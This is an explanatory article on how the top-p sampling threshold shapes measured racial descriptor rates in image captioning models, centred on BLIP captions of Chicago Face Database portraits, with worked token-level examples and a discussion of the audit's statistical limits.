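# How the top-p sampling threshold changes measured bias in image captioning models

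## How a captioning model chooses words and what a descriptor rate measures

An image captioning model writes a short description of a picture, usually a single sentence. The most often cited use is for blind and low-vision people, whose screen readers speak the description aloud. A caption leaves out most of the picture. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a kitchen photograph whose caption mentions only wooden cabinets and black appliances. When the picture shows a person, the caption may include a demographic descriptor, which is a word for the person's race, ethnicity, gender, age, disability or similar attribute. Captioning models use these descriptors more often for some groups than for others, and researchers study the difference as a form of bias.

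The size of the difference depends partly on the sampling threshold, which is not part of the model. At each step, a captioning model assigns a probability to every word it could write next, and a separate procedure picks one. One common procedure, top-p sampling, discards the less likely words before it picks, and the threshold p determines how many it discards. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) ran the captioning model BLIP at five values of p. The share of captions mentioning race peaked at 36 percent for Asian people and stayed at zero for White people.

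### From a picture to a probability for each word

BLIP (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) has a fairly typical design. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns them into a sequence of numerical vectors. A text decoder then writes the caption one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the encoded picture and the tokens already written. A special token starts the caption, and the caption ends when the decoder produces another special token.

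The decoder's output at each step is one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, as Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, explain for language models in general. The result is the full distribution. Because an exponential is never zero, even an absurd continuation keeps some small probability. The probability of a whole caption is the product of its steps:

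P(caption | image) = P(x₁ | image) × P(x₂ | image, x₁) × P(x₃ | image, x₁, x₂) × …

Li and colleagues trained the decoder to give high probability to the captions that accompany pictures in its training data. If the decoder gives "asian" a probability of 0.10 at some step, that number is an estimate of how likely a caption of this picture is to continue with that word, not of how likely the person is to be Asian. It depends on both which race word would fit and whether people mention race at that point at all. A model that could sort faces by race perfectly might still give the word a low probability because caption writers seldom use it.

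### Five ways to pick the next token

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Beam search tracks several partial captions at once. At each step, it extends each one by every possible token, ranks the results by total probability, and keeps the best few (Shaham and Levy, 2021, *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*). Both methods are deterministic, so the same picture always yields the same caption.

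Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so two runs on the same picture can give different captions. Temperature divides all the scores by a constant t before the draw, which sharpens the distribution when t is below 1 and flattens it when t is above 1. Top-k sampling restricts the draw to the k most likely tokens, with the same k at every step. Top-p sampling restricts it to a set whose size depends on how the model has spread its probability at each step.

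In full, top-p sampling works as follows. Rank the tokens from most to least likely. Starting from the top, collect tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. This smallest sufficient set is V_p, the nucleus, and S is the sum of the probabilities in it. Then rescale:

P′(x) = P(x) / S if x is in V_p, and P′(x) = 0 otherwise.

Draw one token from P′, add it to the caption, and start again with the new distribution for the next position.

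Suppose a model has written "a photo of a young" and that only five tokens can follow. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Full distribution | Running total | Top-p at 0.5 | Top-p at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.643 | 0.474 |
| girl | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.263 |
| lady | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.158 |
| asian | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.105 |
| person | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

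At p = 0.5, the probability of "woman" is below the threshold, so the nucleus also includes "girl", and the two have a combined probability of 0.70. At p = 0.9, the nucleus contains four tokens with a combined probability of 0.95. The model cannot choose "asian" at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, "asian" is slightly more likely than in the full distribution, because "person" is excluded and its probability is redistributed among the four remaining tokens.

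A token is in the nucleus if and only if the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it add up to less than p. For "asian", that sum is 0.85. As p decreases, the word's probability at this step therefore stays at 0.10 or slightly higher until p reaches 0.85, where it drops to zero. Over a whole caption, where a descriptor can appear at several positions, lowering p could make the descriptor either more or less likely to appear.

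Whether a word can be sampled depends on more than p. Applying a temperature of 0.5 first lowers the probability of "asian" in the example from 0.10 to about 0.03 and raises the combined probability of the three tokens above it to about 0.96. The word then falls outside the nucleus even at p = 0.9. A sampling setting therefore has to mean the decoding method with all its parameters, including temperature, top-k, the number of beams and any limits on length.

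### Where top-p sampling came from

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced top-p sampling, which they called nucleus sampling, to fix two opposite faults in machine-written text. They had the language model GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. Beam search, which looks for the most probable text, produced bland, repetitive passages, including one that kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text. They attributed the incoherence to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens. Each is improbable, but their combined probability is large enough that the model picks one of them too often. After one bad pick, the model has to continue from a strange context, and the text drifts further.

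A fixed k can cut good tokens when many continuations are reasonable and let in bad ones when only one or two are. The number of tokens in the nucleus changes with the distribution, typically between one and a thousand. "The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" reports that, of the methods tested, nucleus sampling produced text closest to human writing in how predictable its words were. It also scored best on a measure that combines human ratings of quality with diversity.

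Holtzman and colleagues, who did not study captions, distinguish open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, from directed generation, such as translation, where the input tightly constrains the output and beam search usually works well. By that division, captioning is closer to translation. The case for top-p in captioning came from Li and colleagues, who used BLIP to generate synthetic captions as training data and compared beam search with top-p sampling at p = 0.9. A filter rejected more of the sampled captions as mismatched (25 percent against 19), yet models trained on the sampled captions did somewhat better on every captioning and retrieval measure reported. Li and colleagues guessed that beam search produces safe captions of kinds already common in the data, while sampling adds new information.

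Finlayson and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason why cutting the tail works. If a model never underestimates a token's true probability by more than a certain factor, it also cannot overestimate any token's probability by more than a certain amount. A high enough cutoff therefore removes every token that could not really occur, but it also removes some that could. This matters for descriptors because a race word in a caption is often improbable without being wrong, and a rule based only on probabilities cannot distinguish it from a nonsensical word.

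### Descriptor rate and disparity

The descriptor rate for a group is the share of captions of that group's images that contain the kind of descriptor under study. If 20 of 100 captions of images of Asian people mention race or ethnicity, the rate is 20 percent. When the model samples its captions, a second run would give a slightly different count.

Counting descriptors requires a list of words to look for. Wang and colleagues point out that such a list must include every relevant word, exclude irrelevant ones and keep up with changing usage, and that in practice lists may not do any of this reliably. For example, "black" and "white" describe shirts as well as people, so Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, manually read the captions containing such words.

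A disparity compares two groups' rates as a difference or a ratio, and the choice matters when the sampling threshold varies. Suppose the rates are 20 and 5 percent at one threshold and 4 and 1 percent at another. The difference falls from 15 percentage points to 3, while the ratio stays at 4. When the lower rate is zero, as it was for White people in Wolfe and Caliskan's captions, the ratio is undefined.

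### Whether a caption should mention race

A caption that mentions race is not necessarily wrong. For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who were also people of color, non-binary or transgender. Nineteen particularly wanted to know about others' appearance when the conversation was about identity. About half wanted to know so they could learn who appears in films and advertising, or whom they were talking to, and ten wanted to know when they were looking for a particular perspective. But 24 of the 25 thought concrete visual details, such as skin tone, were more appropriate than identity labels when the describer cannot ask the person being described. Several also worried that always including such details would give them more weight than a sighted viewer does.

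Institutions differ on when an image description should mention race or gender. In *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021) compared Facebook's automatic image descriptions with the guidelines of two museums. Facebook left out gender and indicated that it would name race only when the software was unusually confident. The museums recommended describing skin tone where it is clearly visible and naming ethnicity only where it is known. Hanley and colleagues argue that there are three uncertainties, and that resolving one does not resolve the others: whether the software classifies accurately, whether a picture can show the category, and whether the category is relevant in context.

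Facebook's confidence threshold looks similar to the threshold in top-p sampling, but Facebook chose its threshold with sensitive words in mind. Top-p sampling applies the same p to every word, including "asian" and "umbrella", and whether a word remains a candidate depends on which other words were likely at that step.

If mentioning race can be legitimate, the objection must be to mentioning it unequally. Linguists use the term markedness for an asymmetry in which one category needs no explicit signal and the others do. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) summarizes how sociologists and psychologists extended the idea to dominant identities such as whiteness and masculinity. In captioning, an unmarked group is one whose membership captions leave out, as if it were the default. Wolfe and Caliskan use this idea to interpret their captioning test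 as a measure of which groups a model treats as needing description. Human caption writers also treat groups unequally. Zhao and colleagues found that they rarely named the race of white people, and that in 27 percent of the cases where they did, the same caption also mentioned someone of another race.

The asymmetry can appear without any sampling. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, by comparing its scores for "a photo of a person" and a version that named the race. For white faces, CLIP scored the neutral text higher in 51, 54 and 33 percent of images across three datasets, and in two of the datasets the share was markedly lower for the other groups. In the third dataset, CLIP usually scored the text naming the race higher even for white faces, so white is the default only relative to other groups.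 Because the test involves no sampling, the result suggests that the decoding method changes how much of the asymmetry reaches the caption rather than creating it.

Equal rates are not necessarily a good result either, because a model can reach them by naming everyone's race or no one's. Wolfe and Caliskan report that below p = 0.5, BLIP almost always wrote captions like "a photo of a man wearing a grey shirt". The disparity in that range is close to zero, but a blind reader learns very little about the person from these captions.

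### Naming, misnaming and describing favourably

The descriptor rate measures how often captions name a group, whether or not they name it correctly. One model that Zhao and colleagues examined wrongly captioned a picture of people watching a horse and carriage as "a group of indians". For *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 visually impaired users of Be My AI, a description tool that runs on GPT-4. Users said it helped them learn about other people but sometimes got age or gender wrong. Measuring these errors requires a record of how the people in the pictures identify themselves, or at least of how others perceive them, and a choice of denominator. If 30 of 100 captions name a race and 3 of the 30 are wrong, the error rate is 10 percent of the captions that name a race but 3 percent of all captions. Changing p could alter either figure without altering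 the other in proportion.

How favourably captions describe a group has to be measured separately from the descriptor rate. The rate counts a caption that names someone's race correctly in neutral words, but not an insulting caption that leaves race out. In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that "Black" and "Asian" were prominent in several newer models' descriptions of those groups, while "White" was much rarer for white people. They scored the words' sentiment and overlap with known racial stereotypes separately, and on those measures the strongest biases concerned Middle Eastern and Black people. Wang and colleagues likewise treat demeaning people, stereotyping them, failing to recognize them and imposing an identity on them as different harms that need different measurements.

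## BLIP on the Chicago Face Database at five top-p settings

Wolfe and Caliskan ran their captioning test as part of a larger study of whether image-and-language models equate being American with being White. Psychologists had already found that people implicitly exclude non-White Americans from the category "American", and Wolfe and Caliskan looked for the same pattern in three models, including BLIP. Much of the study involved no generated text, but in one test BLIP answered the question "Is this person an American?" about a set of portraits. It answered yes for 96.7 percent of White people, 68.5 percent of Black people, 61.1 percent of Latina/o people and 2.8 percent of Asian people.

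The captioning test used the same portraits but included no question, to see whose race the captions would mention unprompted. It is the only test in the study for which Wolfe and Caliskan report varying the sampling threshold.

### The photographs

The portraits come from the University of Chicago's *Chicago Face Database*, a free collection that psychologists use in research on race and ethnicity. The first version, published in September 2014, had 158 photographs of Black and White people. In August 2015 the university added 439 more, for a total of 597, and extended the collection to Asian and Latina/o people.

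All the volunteers were living or staying in the United States when recruited, and they stated their own race or ethnicity. They face the camera against a white background in identical grey T-shirts, and each face fills the same area of the picture. Wolfe and Caliskan used only the photographs with a neutral expression.

*Race Signaling Features* (Ma, Koltai and colleagues, 2018) lists 109 Asian, 197 Black, 108 Latina/o and 183 White people in the database. Between 49 and 53 percent of each group are women, so gender mix cannot explain why captions mention race more often for one group than for another. Clothing and setting cannot explain it either, because these portraits contain little to describe except the person. In ordinary photographs, groups may differ in how often they appear with other things a caption can mention, such as a dog or a beach.

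Ma and colleagues note that the United States census treats Latino as an ethnicity, which a person of any race can have. They still use it as a racial category because many Americans do. This affects which captions count as wrong, because a Latina woman can also be Black.

### The captioner and the five runs

Wolfe and Caliskan used the version of BLIP with ViT-Base, the smaller of its two image encoders. The training data for this version had gone through CapFilt-L, a process that used a larger model to write and screen captions. This version was the default captioning model in a public release of BLIP.

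BLIP generated one caption for each of the 597 photographs at each top-p setting (0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9), for a total of 2,985 captions. For each setting, the researchers calculated the share of each group's captions that described the person's race or ethnicity.

Wolfe and Caliskan started at 0.5 because lower thresholds produced almost nothing but "a photo of a man wearing a grey shirt" and close variants. They give no descriptor rates below 0.5, but the example suggests that the effect of a low threshold depends on the attribute. A low threshold removed race from the captions but left gender descriptors such as "man" in almost all of them, so an audit of gender words at p = 0.4 would have found many.

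### How often the captions mentioned race

Wolfe and Caliskan report the results as percentages. Multiplied by the group sizes, the percentages give whole numbers of captions.

| Group | Photographs | Lowest rate | 95% interval | Highest rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 109 | 12.84% (14 captions) | 7.8–20.4% | 36.70% (40 captions), at p = 0.7 | 28.2–46.1% |
| Black | 197 | 2.03% (4 captions) | 0.8–5.1% | 18.27% (36 captions), at p = 0.8 | 13.5–24.3% |
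| White | 183 | 0% (0 captions) | 0–1.6% | 0% (0 captions), at every p | 0–1.6% |

Wolfe and Caliskan give no percentages for Latina/o people. They report that captions of these people mentioned race only when the model misidentified the person as Asian or Black.

The Wilson intervals for Asian and Black people give the range of underlying rates compatible with each count if the photographs are a random sample of similar portraits. They are wide because the groups are small. One more caption naming race would raise the rate for Asian people by almost one percentage point.

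The limit for White people is the rate r at which the probability of finding no mention in 183 captions, (1 − r)¹⁸³, falls to 5 percent. That rate is 1.6 percent, so a higher true rate is unlikely. Across all five settings, none of the 915 captions of White people mentioned their race, which makes an average rate above about 0.33 percent unlikely for these particular photographs. The evidence about other White people is weaker than 915 captions might suggest, because the captions describe only 183 people. A model that named White people's race in one caption out of 400 could easily have produced this result.

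Wolfe and Caliskan state the top-p setting for only two of the nonzero rates, the peaks at 0.7 and 0.8. They also report the two lowest rates, but not the settings that produced them. The other values for Asian and Black people, and all values for Latina/o people, appear only as unlabelled points on a chart with an axis from 0 to 100 percent.

### What held at every setting and what moved

At all five thresholds, captions mentioned race most often for Asian people, less often for Black people and never for White people. The size of the disparities varied widely, from 13 to 37 percentage points between Asian and White people and from 2 to 18 points between Black and White people.

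Chance alone is a poor explanation for the changes in the rates for Asian and Black people, although some variation would have occurred even if the threshold had no effect. If the underlying rate for Asian people had been 25 percent at every setting, with 109 captions per setting, the highest and lowest of the five results would typically differ by about 10 points. The actual difference was 24. For Black people, a constant rate of 10 percent would typically produce a difference of about 5 points, and the actual difference was 16.

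It is harder to say whether the threshold affected one group more than the other. From its lowest value to its highest, the rate rose almost threefold for Asian people and ninefold for Black people, but the ninefold increase starts from only four captions. The approximate 95 percent intervals for these ratios overlap, running from 1.7 to 4.9 for Asian people and from 3 to 25 for Black people. Choosing the lowest and highest of five results also exaggerates both ratios.

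The threshold also affects which conclusions an audit could support. At the setting with the lowest rate for Black people, 4 of 197 captions mentioned race, compared with none of 183 for White people. If mentions were unrelated to whether a person was Black or White, all four would fall among the Black people about 7 percent of the time, so an auditor who tested only that setting could not have ruled out that captions mention race equally often for both groups. At p = 0.8, the difference would have been clear, with 36 mentions for Black people and none for White people. Asian and White people differ clearly at every setting, since the lowest count for Asian people was 14.

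The gap between Asian and Black people also depends on the threshold. Wolfe and Caliskan did not print every rate, but the fixed order of the groups limits what the missing rates could be. At p = 0.8, the rate for Black people was 18.27 percent and the rate for Asian people was higher, but no higher than its peak of 36.70 percent, so the gap was at most 18.4 points and could have been close to zero. At p = 0.7, the rate for Asian people was at its peak and the rate for Black people was no higher than 18.27 percent, so the gap was at least 18.4 points.

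Both rates peaked below the highest threshold tested, so making more words available did not always increase mentions of race. The next section works through one caption token by token to show how a rate can rise and then fall. Wolfe and Caliskan print no number for p = 0.9, so the size of the fall is unclear. The two groups may not really peak at different thresholds, because with groups this small, chance could move a peak from 0.7 to 0.8.

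According to the paper's abstract, BLIP mentions the race of Asian people "as much as 36% of the time". The wording is accurate, and the discussion section links the figure to p = 0.7, but the abstract omits both this threshold and the 13 percent result at another setting. The highest of several noisy results also tends to overstate the true rate at that setting. Citing the range for BLIP is therefore better than citing a single number.

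### The words in the captions

When captions mentioned the race of Black people, they used "African American" 92.9 percent of the time. They called Asian people "Asian" and never "Asian American", although everyone pictured had been recruited in the United States. Wolfe and Caliskan see this as consistent with the rest of their study, in which BLIP seldom treated Asian people as American. The contrast may also arise because "African American" is a standard name for a racial group in American English, and a model can learn it as a fixed phrase without linking it to nationality.

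No caption identified a Latina/o person as Latina or Latino, so every mention of race in this group differed from the person's stated category, although some of the people described as Black may also be Black. The descriptor rate for Latina/o people is in effect a rate of misnaming, so it is not comparable with the rates for Asian and Black people.

A low descriptor rate does not necessarily mean that a model treats a group as the default, as the results for Latina/o people show. In a separate test, Wolfe and Caliskan compared the numerical vectors that BLIP assigns to faces and words. They measured how much more closely White faces than another group's faces were associated with words such as "we" and "our", as opposed to "they" and "them". The standardized difference was 0.65 for Latina/o people, 0.51 for Asian people and 0.34 for Black people. By this measure Latina/o people were the furthest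 from "we", yet captions mentioned their race less often than that of Asian or Black people. The comparison is imperfect because the vector test used a differently trained version of BLIP. Still, a model that has not learned to write "latina" in captions will not name the group, whatever else it associates with the faces. The absence of racial descriptors for White people is better evidence that the model treats them as the default, because it agrees with the other tests.

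Some captions were offensive or false. Wolfe and Caliskan found captions that described Asian and Latina women as "oriental". Other captions wrongly described Black people as having afros or dreadlocks, and some men as wearing black ties, although everyone wore the same grey T-shirt. Others commented on women's chest size, even though the pictures show only the head and the top of the shoulders.

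Wolfe and Caliskan do not report how often these captions occurred or at which thresholds. Higher thresholds admit less likely words, so it is reasonable to expect more invented details there, but their results cannot confirm this. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.7 produces captions that describe more than a person's shirt and gender, but it may also add a hairstyle the person does not have.

It is also unclear whether captions with "oriental" contributed to the rates, because Wolfe and Caliskan do not list the words they counted. They write that captions always described Asian people as "Asian", but then report captions that used "oriental". The effect is probably small if such captions were rare, but at the lowest setting for Black people, counting two or three captions differently would change the rate by half or more.

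### Limits of the experiment

The experiment generated one caption per photograph at each setting, so it cannot separate differences among people from randomness in sampling. At p = 0.7, 40 of 109 captions of Asian people mentioned race. The model might always mention race for those 40 people and never for the other 69, or it might have a 37 percent chance of doing so for each of the 109. Both cases produce the same descriptor rate but affect the people described differently. If the model wrote five captions of each person, race would appear at least once for 37 percent of people in the first case and for about 90 percent in the second.

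Repeated captions of each photograph would settle this. A BLIP demonstration hosted by Hugging Face already samples five captions per picture, at p = 0.9. An auditor could also use the database's typicality ratings. Ma and colleagues asked 355 people to rate how typical of its group each face looked, and the auditor could check whether captions mention race mainly for the faces rated most typical. If so, the group rate would hide a large difference between people in the same group.

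Wolfe and Caliskan do not state a temperature or any limits on caption length, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess them. Both can affect the rate. A longer caption, for example, has more positions where a race word can appear. Code for another BLIP demonstration on Hugging Face sets a minimum length of 5 tokens and a maximum of 20, but Wolfe and Caliskan may have used different limits.

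That code also preselects top-p sampling at p = 0.9, with beam search as the alternative, so ordinary users of the demonstration probably got captions generated at p = 0.9. In the published evaluation of BLIP, Li and colleagues used beam search, tracking three partial captions at a time with a maximum length of 20 tokens. The familiar BLIP quality scores and 36 percent figure therefore come from different generation settings. Neither comes from the demonstration's default, for which Wolfe and Caliskan report no rate.

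The tests also included no setting above 0.9, so the results can't be compared with sampling from the full distribution. That baseline would have helped show whether a threshold of 0.7 makes the model mention Asian people's race more often than it learned to or only preserves the learned rate.

Identical studio portraits make the comparison between groups fair, but they are unlike most pictures that people want captioned. A caption for a photograph of a street market can mention stalls, fruit and weather, so race may come up less often than in a caption for a portrait that shows only a face. The rate of 37 percent should therefore not serve as an estimate for everyday photographs. The pattern of whose race goes unmentioned seems to generalize better than the rate. *When AI Describes Race?* examined newer captioning models on a Brazilian dataset and two other collections of faces. It also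 reports that captions often treat white as the default and mention other races explicitly at varying rates.

Earlier audits of human-written captions found that writers rarely mention that a person is white. The zero for White people is what one would expect if BLIP had learned from such captions. Wolfe and Caliskan did not examine BLIP's training captions in detail, which they list as a limitation, so their experiment does not show where the pattern came from.

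### The threshold in BLIP's training data

BLIP's training data included captions written by another model, and Li and colleagues had to choose a sampling setting for those as well. For most of their training data they used existing web datasets, which pair pictures with text found alongside them, and that text often did not describe the picture. A photograph of birds over a lake came with the words "from bridge near my house". Their remedy, CapFilt (short for captioning and filtering), works in four steps:

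1. Train a first model on the web pictures and their original texts, together with a smaller set of pictures that have human-written captions.
2. Make two copies and train both further on human-written captions. One copy becomes a captioner and the other a filter that judges whether a text matches a picture.
3. Have the captioner write one synthetic caption for each web picture, then use the filter to remove poor matches from both the original and the synthetic texts.
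4. Train a new model on the remaining texts and the human-written captions.

Li and colleagues compared top-p sampling at p = 0.9 with beam search by training a new model on the captions from each method and another with no synthetic captions. The retrieval columns below give the percentage of cases in which the model ranked a correct caption first for a picture, or a correct picture first for a caption. CIDEr measures how closely generated captions match human-written ones. COCO is a set of everyday photographs, and NoCaps tests captioning of less familiar objects.

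| Synthetic captions | Share the filter rejected | Finding the caption, COCO | Finding the picture, COCO | CIDEr, COCO | CIDEr, NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.4 | 60.7 | 127.8 | 102.2 |
| Beam search | 19% | 79.6 | 61.9 | 128.9 | 103.5 |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 25% | 80.6 | 63.1 | 129.7 | 105.1 |

Sampled captions improved COCO retrieval about twice as much as beam-search captions did. More text alone does not explain the gains, because scores did not improve when Li and colleagues repeated the original web texts until the dataset was as large as the one with synthetic captions.

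The filter's rejection rates are a less reliable guide to quality. When the captioner and the filter shared most of their parameters, the filter rejected only 8 percent of the sampled captions, and the resulting model did worse. Li and colleagues concluded that a filter too similar to the captioner tends to miss the captioner's mistakes. The figures of 19 and 25 percent therefore measure how often the two models disagreed, which is related to the share of captions that were wrong but not the same as it.

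The experiment compares two decoding methods and uses only one threshold for top-p, so it cannot show whether 0.9 was better than 0.7 or whether diversity itself was responsible. Salesforce, where Li and colleagues worked, nevertheless presents their guess about diversity as a finding.

The version of BLIP that Wolfe and Caliskan tested was trained on captions made in this way by a captioner with the larger image encoder. Their results therefore depended on two sampling thresholds, the p = 0.9 that the captioner used to write training data and the one that the finished model used to describe the portraits. If sampling at 0.9 produced more captions with the word "asian" than beam search would have, the new model was trained on more examples of the word and may have given it a higher probability at every threshold. The filter would not necessarily have prevented this, because it removed captions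 that did not match the picture, and captions that do match can still mention race for one group only.

Li and colleagues measured retrieval and overall caption quality, but not how often captions mention race. To test whether the top-p threshold used to generate training captions affects how often a model mentions race, a researcher could generate synthetic captions at several values of p, train a separate model on each set, and have all the models caption the same faces at the same sampling setting.

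## Why the rate can rise and then fall: one caption worked through token by token

In Wolfe and Caliskan's test, BLIP mentioned race most often at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, although 0.9 gave it more words to choose from. The arithmetic of top-p sampling alone can produce such a peak. Raising p first lets a race word into the nucleus, which increases the rate. Raising it further lets in other words, which reduce the race word's share of the probability and so lower the rate.

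### One word at one step

Let q be a word's probability in the full distribution and C the combined probability of the words ranked above it. With S again standing for the combined probability of the nucleus, the word's probability at that step is:

P′(word) = 0 if C ≥ p, and P′(word) = q / S if C < p.

Just after p passes C, the word is the last one in the nucleus, so S equals C + q. This is the smallest S can be while the word is in the nucleus, so the word enters at its highest probability, q / (C + q). As p rises further, more words enter the nucleus, S grows in steps towards 1, and the word's probability falls in steps to q.

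If the model gives a word a probability of 0.20 and only one other word is more likely, at 0.65, the first word's chance of being sampled is zero up to p = 0.65. It then jumps to 0.235 and declines to 0.20 as p rises to 1.

Because S is at least p, top-p sampling can multiply a word's probability at one step by at most 1/p. The largest possible increase is therefore 11 percent at p = 0.9, 43 percent at p = 0.7 and 100 percent at p = 0.5. Holtzman and colleagues warned that top-k sampling makes unsuitable words more likely whenever it keeps them. Top-p sampling rescales in the same way, raising the probability of every word in the nucleus, whether or not it suits the picture.

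People sometimes lower p to exclude a word. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) gives an example in which a model has written "the quick brown" and might continue with the Chinese word for fox. A user who wants English text can lower p to 0.7, which excludes the Chinese word and divides its probability among "fox", "dog" and "cube". A low threshold can exclude a race word in the same way.

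### Two groups and one caption

The probabilities of the steps multiply, so if any word before the descriptor is outside the nucleus at its step, the descriptor cannot appear, however likely it would have been at its own step. Words after the descriptor don't affect the rate, because a caption is counted once it contains the descriptor.

The following example uses invented probabilities, not BLIP's. All pictures of group A share one set of probabilities, and all pictures of group B share another. Every caption begins "a photo of", and the descriptor can appear only directly after "an".

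| Step | Token | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "a photo of" | a | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| | an | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| | third token | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| | fourth token | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| | fifth token | 0.03 | – |
| After "an" | the descriptor | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | second token | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | third token | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | fourth token | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the full distribution, the descriptor rate for group A is 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 percent. At p = 0.6, "a" alone reaches the threshold, so the model never writes "an" and the rate is zero. At p = 0.7, the first nucleus contains "a" and "an", with a combined probability of 0.85. The second contains the descriptor and one other token, also with 0.85. The rate is therefore:

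(0.20 / 0.85) × (0.60 / 0.85) = 0.235 × 0.706 = 16.6 percent.

At p = 0.9, each nucleus takes in one more token, and the rate falls:

(0.20 / 0.93) × (0.60 / 0.95) = 0.215 × 0.632 = 13.6 percent.

The same calculation for both groups gives these rates:

| p | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0 points | undefined |
| 0.7 | 16.6% | 0% | 16.6 points | infinite |
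| 0.8 | 16.6% | 9.7% | 6.9 points | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 13.6% | 8.1% | 5.5 points | 1.68 |
| 1 | 12.0% | 7.2% | 4.8 points | 1.67 |

An audit of the model would find no disparity at p = 0.6. At p = 0.7, it would find that the model names group A and never names group B, and at p = 1, that it names group A 1.67 times as often as group B. Each result would accurately describe the model at the sampling setting used.

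Group A's rate is highest when p is above 0.65 and at most 0.85, and group B's is highest when p is above 0.75 and at most 0.85. Among the five thresholds in the table, group A reaches its peak at 0.7 and group B at 0.8. Group A's peak rate is 38 percent higher than its rate in the full distribution, so the threshold can make a model mention a group more often than it learned to.

The two groups differ only in how likely the model is to write "an" after "a photo of". Once it has written "an", the racial descriptor is equally likely for both groups. An auditor who compared only the descriptor's probability at that point would find no difference, because the whole disparity comes from the probability of "an", which has no racial meaning of its own.

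Rescaling at every step also changes the relative probabilities of whole captions. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) give a toy model with four symbols in which the string "ab" is more probable than "ba" before top-k sampling rescales each step, and less probable afterwards. Top-p sampling can reverse the order of two captions in the same way, because the amount of probability it cuts varies from step to step. A caption gains more probability if it passes through steps where the cut is large.

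Gareev and colleagues also tested an alternative that removes the same tokens but rescales the probabilities of whole texts at once, so the remaining texts keep their relative probabilities. In most configurations, its output resembled human writing less than ordinary top-k or top-p output did. The distortion therefore seems to be part of why top-k and top-p work well, so developers have little reason to remove it just to measure bias more cleanly.

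### A possible explanation for the BLIP results

The example resembles the BLIP results, where the rate peaked at p = 0.7 for Asian people and at 0.8 for Black people. The usual descriptors, "Asian" and "African American", both follow "an", while the standard caption at low thresholds begins "a photo of a man". If "a" was somewhat more probable in captions of Black people, "an" would have entered the nucleus at a higher threshold for them, and their rate would have peaked at a higher threshold too, as observed.

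This is a possible explanation, but nobody has confirmed it from BLIP's token probabilities, which Wolfe and Caliskan do not report. Chance could also have moved either peak by one setting. Some captions may also have mentioned race later in the sentence, where the choice between "a" and "an" after "a photo of" would not matter.

A researcher could easily test this explanation, however, by giving BLIP each portrait with the words "a photo of" and checking the probabilities of "a" and "an". The probabilities of the words ranked above "an" should add up to less than 0.7 for many portraits of Asian people, and to between 0.7 and 0.8 for more of the portraits of Black people.

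Raising p never removes a word from a nucleus, so every caption that is possible at 0.7 is still possible at 0.9. If the underlying rate for Asian people really fell after 0.7, it fell because newly admitted words took probability from the descriptor or the words leading to it.

The peak is also a poor guide to the rate in the full distribution. In "a photo of an asian", the descriptor is the fifth token, and at p = 0.7 each of the five steps can multiply the probability by at most 1/0.7. If no descriptor came later than the fifth token and the temperature was 1, a rate of 36.7 percent could come from a rate of only about 6 percent in the full distribution. That would require unusually large cuts at every step, so the true rate is probably well above 6 percent, but it can't be calculated from the published results.

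### A rate of zero at every setting tested

A descriptor that lies beyond the first 90 percent of probability at its step has a measured rate of zero at every threshold up to 0.9, even if it is not very rare. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) criticizes top-p sampling because it can exclude a word with a probability of up to 1 − p when likelier words already cover p. For example, GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p sampling at p = 0.95 excludes "was", although "My name was" is good English.

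Suppose a third invented group, C, has the descriptor "white". After "a photo of", the model gives "a" a probability of 0.90. After "a", it gives "man" 0.61, "woman" 0.30, "white" 0.08 and one other word 0.01. In the full distribution, 7.2 percent of captions (0.90 × 0.08) describe the person as white, the same rate as for group B. But "man" and "woman" have a combined probability of 0.91, so "white" stays out of the nucleus until p exceeds 0.91. An audit at p = 0.9 would report 8.1 percent for group B and zero for group C.

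BLIP's rate of zero for White people is uncertain in the same way. BLIP might still call someone white when sampling from the full distribution, and even a low rate there would give a very different ratio between groups than a rate of zero. Generating a few thousand more captions at p = 0.9 would not reveal that rate, because a word outside the nucleus cannot appear in any of them.

### Words that are already the most likely

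The top-ranked word at a step has nothing above it, so C is zero and the word is in the nucleus at every threshold. Its chance of being sampled can only fall as p rises. If the choice is between "man" at 0.6 and "woman" at 0.4, any p of 0.6 or less gives "man". Over 100 pictures with these probabilities, sampling from the full distribution would produce about 60 captions with "man" and 40 with "woman", while p = 0.5 would produce 100 with "man". Low thresholds therefore exaggerate majorities. Finlayson and colleagues note that sampling becomes greedy decoding once every nucleus has shrunk to one token.

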